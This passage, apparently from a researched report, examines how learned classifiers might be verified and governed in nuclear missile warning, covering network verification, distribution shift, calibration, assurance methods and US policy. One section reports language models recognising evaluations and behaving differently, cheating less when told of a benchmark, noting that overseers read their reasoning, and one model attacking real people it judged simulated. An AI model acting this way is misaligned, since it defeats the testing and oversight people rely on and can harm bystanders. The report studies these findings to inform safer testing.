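- If h₁ is 0, the score is −h₂, which cannot exceed 0.
- If h₁ is positive, b must be above 0.8. Then h₂ equals b − s, and the score is b + 3s − 2, which is at most −0.4.

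Neither case allows a score above 0.25, so the requirement holds for every slow object, whatever its brightness.

With 300 nodes there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is more than 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of them. It temporarily allows nodes to hold inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into separate cases only after repairing it five times. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the nodes, the limits on node values determined the rest.

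### What the proofs established and what they left out

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. Of the 171 combinations of requirement and network, Reluplex proved that the requirement held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. For example, it proved that 42 networks meet two requirements never to advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

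Thirty-five of the counterexamples broke the same requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The requirement was wrong, a validation failure that verification happened to expose. In the remaining counterexample, a network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

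All ten requirements concerned one advisory at one moment, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories. Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. A proof that a missile classifier scores each event correctly would likewise not show how the warning system behaves as the scores change from second to second.

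Reluplex also rounded its arithmetic to save time, so its proofs were not completely guaranteed.

ACAS Xu was a favourable case for verification. Each table entry supplied a correct answer to check the network against, and the inputs were a few numbers with clear physical meaning. A network that classifies infrared images has no such table, and nobody can write a precise formula for "looks like a missile plume".

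### How large a network can the tools handle?

An annual competition gives the best public measure of neural network verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

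| Network | Adjustable numbers | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten requirements from 2017, with 116 seconds for each problem |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | That tiny changes to a small picture do not alter the answer |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same for a larger picture, with changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

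The time allowed for ACAS Xu shows how much faster the tools have become. In 2017 Reluplex needed more than four and a half days to prove one requirement for 41 networks, an average of about 2.7 hours each. The size limit has increased less, since VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, was already included in 2022. Size also doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are so hard to verify that the competition's versions have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of pictures correctly.

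The 94 percent figure comes from problems that the organisers and competitors chose, so it doesn't predict success on a new network. The tools also make mistakes. The competition recorded one wrong or unsupported answer by the winner, 94 by the tool in fourth place, and 955 by a tool with a last-minute bug. It recorded none for the runner-up, which an AI coding agent wrote in two months for two researchers. A military that relied on such a proof would want a second program to check it, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs in a form that allows this.

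A missile classifier that used only a few numbers, such as speed and altitude, might be small enough for a thorough proof. For a network that takes whole images as input, engineers could probably prove only that small changes to particular recordings do not change the answer. These tools are far from able to handle large language models.

### Requirement-based tests and adversarial inputs

A tester can still check a learned component against written requirements, but choosing the test inputs is harder. With a written rule, the tester can pick values on either side of each threshold. A network has no written thresholds, and its output may change in unexpected places. Aviation standards for critical software require tests that exercise every decision in the code. Such tests reveal little about a network, because it runs nearly the same sequence of multiplications for every input.

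Engineers can compensate by testing how a learned component's output changes when its input changes. For instance, if the component classifies an object as a missile, making the object slightly brighter should not change the classification to a cloud. The 2026 competition includes requirements of this kind for networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. It also includes if-then requirements, such that if sensor readings fall within certain ranges, the estimate must fall within a certain range. A team could likewise turn an old rule that it trusts into a requirement for the network that replaces it.

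An adversarial input is one altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Katz and colleagues searched for such inputs around five arbitrary ACAS Xu inputs. Near one, a change of 0.05 on the network's input scale could alter the advisory, but no change of 0.025 or less could. Near another, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory. A test that passes at one point therefore gives little assurance about other points.

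Training can make a network more resistant to small changes in its input, but this lowers its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a network, trained with recent methods, that classifies 84 percent of small colour pictures correctly. It is provably correct for only 66 percent when an adversary may shift every colour value by up to 2/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice. The solver ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the pictures, so at least some of the gap reflects missing proofs rather than actual weaknesses. A network trained for shifts of up to 8/255 classified 57 percent of the pictures correctly and was provably correct for 35 percent under shifts of that size.

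A state planning an attack cannot edit a satellite's pixels as freely as a researcher can edit a picture, but it can choose its fuels, trajectories and decoys, and it may be able to test them against a copy of the classifier or a similar one. A proof that small pixel changes do not affect the classifier's output would not cover a new fuel, which could alter the whole plume.

### Reliability statistics when the signals change

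The 3/n bound applies to a network as it does to any program, if the trials are independent and representative. With learned components, the trials are often unrepresentative because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and those in training and testing.

In the competition report, researchers trained a network on German traffic signs, and it correctly classified 96 percent of new German signs, 88 percent of Belgian signs and 82 percent of Chinese signs. The researchers had already removed every type of sign that the German set lacked. A bound on the error rate calculated from the German tests would have been correct for Germany but not for China, where the error rate was several times as high. In missile warning, a new satellite could cause a similar shift even if the missiles stayed the same, because its images would differ from those used in training.

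Reusing the same test data also weakens the bound. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a classifier, each of which misses 1.5 percent of launches, and test them all on the same 300 launches. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one detects all 300 is about two in three. The developers would choose that version, and the 3/n rule would wrongly put its miss rate below 1 percent. To avoid this, another team has to keep a fresh set of launches for one final test.

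To recognise attacks, a network would have to learn from test launches and simulations, and it may learn to recognise the simulator instead. Zech and colleagues found a comparable problem in a 2018 study of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which could help them predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. In three of five comparisons, they performed significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. If every attack in the training data came from a simulator and every harmless event from a real satellite, a network could score 100 percent by detecting the simulator's unnaturally clean background, and a test on data from the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

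### Recognising an unfamiliar signal

One proposed remedy is a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. It might measure how far a new signal lies from known ones, or compare the outputs of several trained networks for disagreement. Operators could then treat the classifier's answer to a flagged input with caution.

Such detectors can fail badly on some kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to score how typical a picture was of a collection of animal and vehicle pictures. The models gave photographs of house numbers higher scores than the pictures they were trained on. Testing such a detector only on random noise might have made it seem reliable.

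The false alarm of September 1983, attributed to reflected sunlight, shows why it is difficult to detect unfamiliar signals in missile warning. A detector compares signals by the features it measures, and a bright reflection may match a rocket plume in those features. The detector would then classify the reflection as familiar. It would work well for signals that look unusual, but those are also the ones officers are most likely to question without its help.

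Testers can estimate this risk by leaving out one kind of unfamiliar signal at a time, such as lunar echoes, and checking whether a detector built from the others catches it. The sample size is the number of kinds, so a thousand recordings of lunar echoes count as one. If a detector catches all of ten kinds that it was not built for, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of missing the next kind is 26 percent. This bound assumes that the next kind resembles a random draw from the same population.

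A real attack would also be unfamiliar, so software that dismisses whatever the detector flags may dismiss the attack. Treating every flagged input as hostile would repeat what NORAD reportedly did with unexplained outages. The flag is useful mainly as a reason to consult a different sensor.

### What a stated confidence means

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance of being a missile, about 80 of them should be missiles. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) showed that many accurate networks were overconfident, and that adjusting a single number after training corrected most of the overconfidence. However, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration generally worsened as the test data became less like the training data.

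A more basic problem in missile warning is that missiles are rare. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and harmless events, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. An output of 99 percent then means that a missile is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce such a signal. If only one event in 10,000 is a missile in daily use, Bayes' rule gives odds of 99 to 9,999, so the officer's screen would show 99 percent when the true probability is about 1 percent.

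Developers can correct this if they know how common missiles are. They can then check the result against test launches, which happen often enough to provide data. They cannot check a stated probability that a launch is part of an attack, because there are no cases to compare it with. The Pentagon's 2026 request for software that issues warnings with a stated level of confidence doesn't solve this problem.

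### Fault trees and redundancy

A fault tree can include a learned component as a single box, with a measured chance of error for each condition, such as low sun or heavy cloud. But analysts can no longer trace a dangerous output back through the component's logic, as they could with the five invented rules, where a few lines of algebra showed that every cut set included a false detection by the satellite.

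A solver can find some cut sets in a learned network. Engineers can use it to check whether any satellite reading leads to high confidence while the radar reports nothing. If the solver finds one, an error by the satellite alone is a cut set. If it proves that none exists, the network requires both sensors. This check would be important for software that merges several sensors' data in one network. Dual phenomenology puts an AND gate between the satellite and the radar, but a merged network has that gate only if training happened to produce it. It is simpler to keep the two classifiers separate and combine their outputs with a written rule.

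Separate classifiers can still share training data. If two companies train on the same simulated attacks, and the simulator draws decoys incorrectly, both products may make the same mistake. The fault tree should then include the training data as a common cause, which can cause most of a vote's failures even when it causes only a tenth of each classifier's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, found that when two language models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Shared data is one likely reason, though similar designs may contribute.

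A better backup for a learned classifier would use a different sensor and a different method. A program that calculates a trajectory from radar measurements using the laws of motion can also be wrong, but a badly simulated plume is unlikely to be the cause.

### Why retraining reopens the evidence

When a programmer edits one rule, reviewers can see the change and work out which tests to repeat. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so an improvement in one place may cause an error elsewhere. Earlier test results, proofs, calibration and detector thresholds apply only to the old network, and the period of parallel running has to start again.

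ACAS Xu is divided into 45 networks, so after retraining the one that disagreed with the table, engineers would have to repeat the proofs for that network but could keep those for the other 44. Modern solvers are also fast enough that a team can rerun a set of proofs overnight, but it can't repeat a year of live signals or hundreds of exercises with crews that quickly.

A 2026 version of the format engineers use to write requirements for these solvers can describe several networks at once. In principle, a team can use it to check whether an old and a new network ever give different answers within a given range of inputs. A proof would cover every input in that range, but it is harder than a proof about one network because the solver has to handle both sets of nodes together.

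A component that kept learning while in service would never have a stable version to test. For a warning system, it would be safer to freeze each version, keep the previous one available, and treat every update as a new component.

### AMLAS: building the argument

AMLAS is the best-known method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). Each of its six stages produces part of an assurance case. The right-hand column applies the stages to an imagined classifier that can dismiss infrared events.

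| Stage | What developers have to show | For the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | How the component could contribute to harm in the wider system | A wrong dismissal could hide a launch, and a wrong acceptance could raise an alarm |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | A maximum miss rate for launches, including those seen through thin cloud |
| Data management | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Launches and harmless events for each season, region and sun angle |
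| Model learning | A suitable type of model that meets the targets in the developers' own tests | A reason for choosing a large network over a small one that a solver can check |
| Verification | Independent tests on data the developers have not used, or proofs | A held-back set of launches, with results for each condition |
| Deployment | Safe behaviour inside the real system, including when the component errs | Live parallel running, and a plan for unfamiliar signals |

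The stages are iterative, so the team may have to return to its data after a failure in verification. Under AMLAS, developers should also log erroneous behaviour and explain why the remaining errors are tolerable.

AMLAS would have helped with some of the problems described above. Its separate data sets prevent developers from choosing a version because it happened to do well in the final test, and its question about completeness might prompt someone to ask for recordings from near the equinox, when sunlight misled the Soviet satellite. But AMLAS supplies the structure of an argument and leaves the developers to set the targets and provide the evidence. For missed attacks, an honest team could not complete the data stage, because it could not show that simulated attacks represented real ones completely or accurately. The assurance case could still record this gap clearly, which is better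 than hiding it behind an overall accuracy figure.

AMLAS would be harder to apply to a language model bought from a commercial laboratory, because the military probably could not inspect most of the training data.

### Simple rules around a learned part

Another design limits what the learned part can do, because nobody can fully verify it. A few simple rules, which engineers can check completely, filter its output before it reaches the rest of the system. For ACAS Xu, such a rule could block "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft was directly ahead.

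In a warning system, the effect depends on how the rules limit the learned component. Suppose the existing rules produce 78 false alerts a year, as in the earlier examples, and miss 1 percent of real launches. Developers add a classifier that dismisses 90 percent of false alerts but also 2 percent of real launches. In one design, it can dismiss any alert. In another, it cannot dismiss an alert that meets a strict rule, such as matching tracks from satellite and radar. Suppose also that 90 percent of the real launches the existing rules report meet the strict rule, as do 10 percent of the false alerts. All these numbers are invented.

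| Design | False alerts a year | Launches missed | Launches missed if the classifier dismisses all it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules only | 78 | 1% | 1% |
| Classifier may dismiss any alert | 7.8 | 3% | 100% |
| Strict rule protects some alerts | 14.8 | 1.2% | 10.9% |

The design limits false alarms because the classifier can only remove alerts, so there can never be more than 78, however badly it performs. To limit misses, the system also needs a rule that the classifier cannot overrule. The strict rule meets this need and limits the damage even if the classifier fails completely on a new kind of attack, but it also keeps some false alerts that the classifier would have removed.

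Designers could also let the classifier raise its own alerts, which might catch launches that the existing rules miss. The number of false alerts would then have no upper limit, so another rule would have to restrict the classifier's alerts to the lowest level of conference.

The guarantee depends on the strict rule. The figure of 10.9 percent assumes that 90 percent of the launches in a new kind of attack would still meet the rule, and an enemy who knew the rule would try to avoid meeting it. The rule may also take effect too late. If it needs radar confirmation, the classifier could wrongly dismiss a satellite detection during the several minutes before that confirmation arrives, so a dismissed alert should stay available until the radar has had time to respond. Both problems concern a written rule, so the methods for checking written rules apply in full.

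### Could learned parts reduce false alarms?

Agahi argues in favour of learned components. Besides the software Northrop Grumman was developing to reduce false missile tracks, she suggests AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches and find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. She cites no measured results for any of these uses.

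The best measurements come from medicine. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared a learned system with the original readings of mammograms. The system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data, and missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points. A learned component can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once if it extracts more information from the same images. But the researchers had records from thousands of women and knew which of them later proved to have cancer. Similar evidence could be available to test a missile classifier on harmless events and test launches, but not on attacks.

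If two independent sensors each produced 7.8 false alerts a year instead of 78, accidental overlaps between them would fall from one every eight or nine years to about one every 860 years. Classifiers with shared blind spots would reduce these overlaps much less.

Past alarms give a rough idea of where better classification might help. A learned classifier could have recognised the falling rocket body of October 1979, and perhaps the sunlight of 1983, if its training data had included similar events. A classifier of sensor signals could not have helped with the computer faults of November 1979 and June 1980, or with the real missiles of March 1980. A fault detector might have caught the random numbers of June 1980, but the simpler message checks that NORAD added afterwards would have caught them too.

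### Language models that suspect a test

Language models raise a further problem for test evidence because they could affect a warning without processing sensor data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But if Blair was right that NORAD gave intelligence one of three votes on whether an attack was under way, a model that summarised intelligence could help decide that vote.

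The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It reports that in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

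A reliability bound assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in the tests. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 300 simulated crises, which would normally put its failure rate below 1 percent. If in 96 percent of them it considered that it might be in a test, only 12 runs show how it behaves when it does not consider this. In the worst case, where its behaviour depends entirely on whether it considers this, 12 successes give an upper bound of 22 percent on its failure rate. The true effect could be anywhere from nothing to this extreme, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

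Experiments disagree about the size and direction of the gap between models' behavior in tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar real work. All six behaved less safely in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

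*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that it calls very tentative. Adding one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Evidence about how one version responds to tests may therefore not apply to the next.

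Anthropic's own audit used tools that examine a model's internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the audit found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure was 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, which a buyer would need to know.

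A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from real ones by examining the internal activity of an older open model, Llama 3.3. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a military customer might not have. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

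Testers can run the same simulated crisis many times, changing only the clues about whether it is a test and what the test is for, and measure how much the model's advice changes. This would not work with human crews, who would remember earlier runs. If the advice stays the same, the test results are more credible, though the model might still respond to a clue the testers did not vary.

The opposite mistake, taking a real event for a test, may be more dangerous in missile warning. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were simulated. A model used for missile warning would have encountered large missile attacks only in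 exercises, simulations and fiction, so it would have good statistical reasons to classify a real one as another drill.

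## Who decides whether AI may be used in nuclear warning, and on what evidence?

In the United States, the president and the Defense Department decide whether the military may use AI in nuclear warning. Congress can set conditions, but by early December 2026 it seems to have enacted none specific to nuclear warning. This account draws on laws, a presidential memorandum, draft bills and public declarations, and may be incomplete because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

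| Document | Status | Whom it binds | Evidence required | Does it reach warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | Law, but worded as a statement of policy | Nobody, in any enforceable way | None stated | Warning is not among the safeguards it names |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Department policy, under revision | Defense Department | Performance under realistic conditions | Only as part of a weapon system |
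| MIL-STD-882E on system safety | Military standard | Programmes and contractors that have to use it | Analysis of hazards and software | Yes, if the programme uses it |
| NSPM-11 on AI in national security | Presidential policy | Executive agencies | Testing and validation, with no pass mark | Only in general terms |
| Senate committee's draft 2027 defence act | Bill | Defense Department, if enacted | Realistic operational testing | Its nuclear ban concerns launch |
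| US-China statement of November 2024 | Declaration | Nobody, legally | None | No |

### Informing a decision and executing it

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covered missile warnings, which inform that decision. But it was easy to keep, since an officer who read a confidence level off a screen and repeated it to the president would have counted as a human in the loop.

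Congress used narrower wording in December 2024. Section 1638 of the annual defence act is titled "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Such provisions normally express an opinion and do not create a duty. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the key sentence, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and which lists three: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A false warning could occur without compromising any of these three safeguards.

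Encode, the advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while leaving final authorisation to a human. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode also calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, but given the 2022 review, it was at most the first that Congress enacted.

In October 2024, the Biden White House issued a stricter rule in guidance accompanying National Security Memorandum 25. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing these decisions. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and the guidance on 5 June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies but does not mention nuclear weapons or early warning.

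The ban may have returned in the classified annex or in a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) says Trump promised to speed up military AI without breaking the constitutional chain of command. The memorandum does contain that phrase, but it leaves open how much of a warning a machine may produce before that warning reaches the chain of command.

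The defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, did not obviously fill the gap. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's AI provisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's main nuclear provisions and mentions none on AI in nuclear command.

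### What the Pentagon has to test

NSPM-11 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which comes close to the problem of unanticipated inputs. The memorandum does not specify what failure rate would count as reliable or how far outside the intended conditions a test should go.

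Those details may come later. The memorandum set a 3 October deadline for the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods to two White House officials. The methods would become public only "where appropriate". The memorandum also called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The organisation that wants a system can therefore also judge the evidence for it. Suppliers also have less say than before, because the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that doubted its model's fitness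 for missile warning could tell the Pentagon, but it could not switch the model off.

Critics fear that speed will take priority over testing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a new weapons policy compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement. The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not order shorter tests, but an official in a hurry may regard a year of parallel running as an unnecessary barrier.

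Gallego was writing about Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 version requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that they have performed well under realistic conditions. The directive covers weapon systems but not unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a satellite that only detects missiles, although the satellite's data may matter more to a nuclear decision than any weapon's software.

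NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the directive by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and recommended tighter definitions. There seems to be no public report of its release since then. The Pentagon said in a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been in the loop and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software.

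MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, could apply to warning more directly, though it covers contractors only when their contracts require it. Analysts rate each hazard by severity and probability, and the worse the combination, the more senior the official who must accept the remaining risk. For software, where probability is hard to estimate, they instead combine severity with the software's degree of control. Software whose display requires an operator to act immediately ranks higher than software that only supplies information for a decision, and higher-ranked software needs more analysis and testing.

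A warning system could fall into either group. An analyst who believes officers have the time and data to check a warning would rank the system's software lower and require less evidence. The amount of testing therefore depends partly on whether the analyst assumes officers can make that check, which nobody has publicly measured.

The Pentagon has also published guidance on testing AI, including a 2024 manual for operational testers and a 2025 guidebook for developmental tests. The manual can bind the department's own testers, but the guidebook is only advisory. Neither is specific to nuclear warning.

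### What Congress might add

The most detailed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The sponsors probably meant to stop a machine from making the decision, but a lawyer might argue that the ban also covers a president who relies on an AI-generated warning.

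The ban is part of a broader framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The framework draws heavily on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable.

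For early warning, two less prominent provisions could matter more than the launch ban. The first would have the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation ensure that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". That office is separate from the programmes it tests, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The second would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NORAD kept no such records of its computer faults before June 1980.

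Other senators proposed different boundaries. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises a bill that would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt her proposal. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), which Gillibrand published, would class any AI use relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence". It comes closest of all these texts to covering warning, because the Pentagon counts detecting and assessing an attack among the functions of nuclear command and control.

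The provisions described here come from the June draft and were not law in early December. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the committee's bill and the one the House had passed in July. That text still needed the approval of both chambers and the president.

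### Is there a limit on false alarms?

None of the laws, presidential memoranda, bills or declarations discussed here sets a numerical limit on false alarms or missed attacks, or specifically requires independent testing of AI in nuclear warning before the military relies on it. Existing law does require operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, but a new classifier might be added through a software update to a system that passed its tests years earlier.

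Limits may exist in secret. A contract for a warning satellite would probably contain one, and censors removed the performance measures from the 2011 instruction on missile warning. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the military meets its standard, misses it, or has none.

A public limit on false alarms would be practical only for minor alerts, which are frequent enough to measure. By the 3/T rule, showing that serious false alarms occur less than once a decade would take 30 years without one. But if the old software produces 78 minor false alerts a year, chance would usually change the count by no more than about 17 in either direction, so running a new component in parallel for a year would show whether it had halved the number. Publishing the ratio of the new count to the old would reveal little about what the sensors can detect.

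### What governments have declared

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who saw both opportunities and risks in nuclear AI, had argued for such a step in an article earlier that year. In their 2026 review, they call China's agreement valuable but only a first step. They also report that nuclear AI has low priority at the Pentagon, but that work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

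The US-China statement is a political declaration that doesn't require either country to prove anything to the other, and its wording allows both to automate every step before the decision. In 2022, Britain and France had joined the United States in a broader promise to keep human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are not parties to either declaration. Russia's absence matters most for the risk of accidental war because, in the model by Barrett and colleagues, Russia has almost no time to assess a launch from a nearby submarine.

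US Strategic Command has taken a position similar to the Lima statement. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His remark was a statement of intent, and it allows AI to process the warnings on which he would act.

Other countries could not easily check any of these promises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare them with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. No comparable measurement would show whether a warning center's software used machine learning, or how much its officers relied on it. Fujimoto and Benz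 see more promise, for now, in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For early warning, one safeguard might be an agreement to keep satellite and radar assessments separate until a person has seen both. Countries could not directly verify each other's compliance, but officers would know what their own side had agreed to.

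### Would AI give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data in a crisis. Agahi thinks software that brings the data together faster could help officials make better decisions under pressure, but she warns against relying on it too much.

Faster processing would probably save little time. By Marsh's 1985 figures, even instant software could have saved at most about a minute on the first satellite report and labelling the event. Most of the delay came from waiting for a missile to come into a radar's view, which no software can shorten. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, skipping that wait gives American leaders five more minutes to respond to land-based missiles. But skipping it means dropping dual phenomenology, which leaders could do without AI.

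Supporters could answer that a good enough classifier would make a warning from satellites alone trustworthy. That might be true for familiar false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds. But this claim needs the strongest evidence, because radar is valuable for catching errors in the infrared data that nobody foresaw. Still, even one extra minute would be valuable if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

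Sceptics reply that nobody can validate AI for an event that has never happened. This objection is strong for missed attacks but much weaker for false alarms. It also applies to the written rules already in service, so it supports being cautious with both kinds of software and leaving the old rules in place while a learned component is being tested.

Agahi argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Language models could in principle supply some of that context, but Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which five of them played national leaders and all escalated, sometimes suddenly. A later study of 12 newer models found similar risks. Those models are now old, and the experiments tested decisions rather than the assessment of warnings, but the results are a reason to test an advisory model separately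 from a detector.

A third group accepts the ban on machine launches but considers it too narrow. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls a law requiring human oversight "essential but insufficient" because automation bias and shorter decision times can weaken the person's control. The person deciding may be free to refuse but have only the information the software has selected.

Defenders of the narrow rule can reasonably answer that a ban on machine launches is easy to state and hard to misread. A ban on AI in "informing" decisions would need a definition that separates new software from old, because computers have helped to produce warnings for decades. It could also block a tool that reduced false alarms.

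But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how little the narrow rule on launch decisions covers. People kept control of the weapons throughout. NORAD could have complied with every launch rule described here and still tested software on its live system, sent missile counts over its lines without checking them, and prompted SAC's crews to start their engines.
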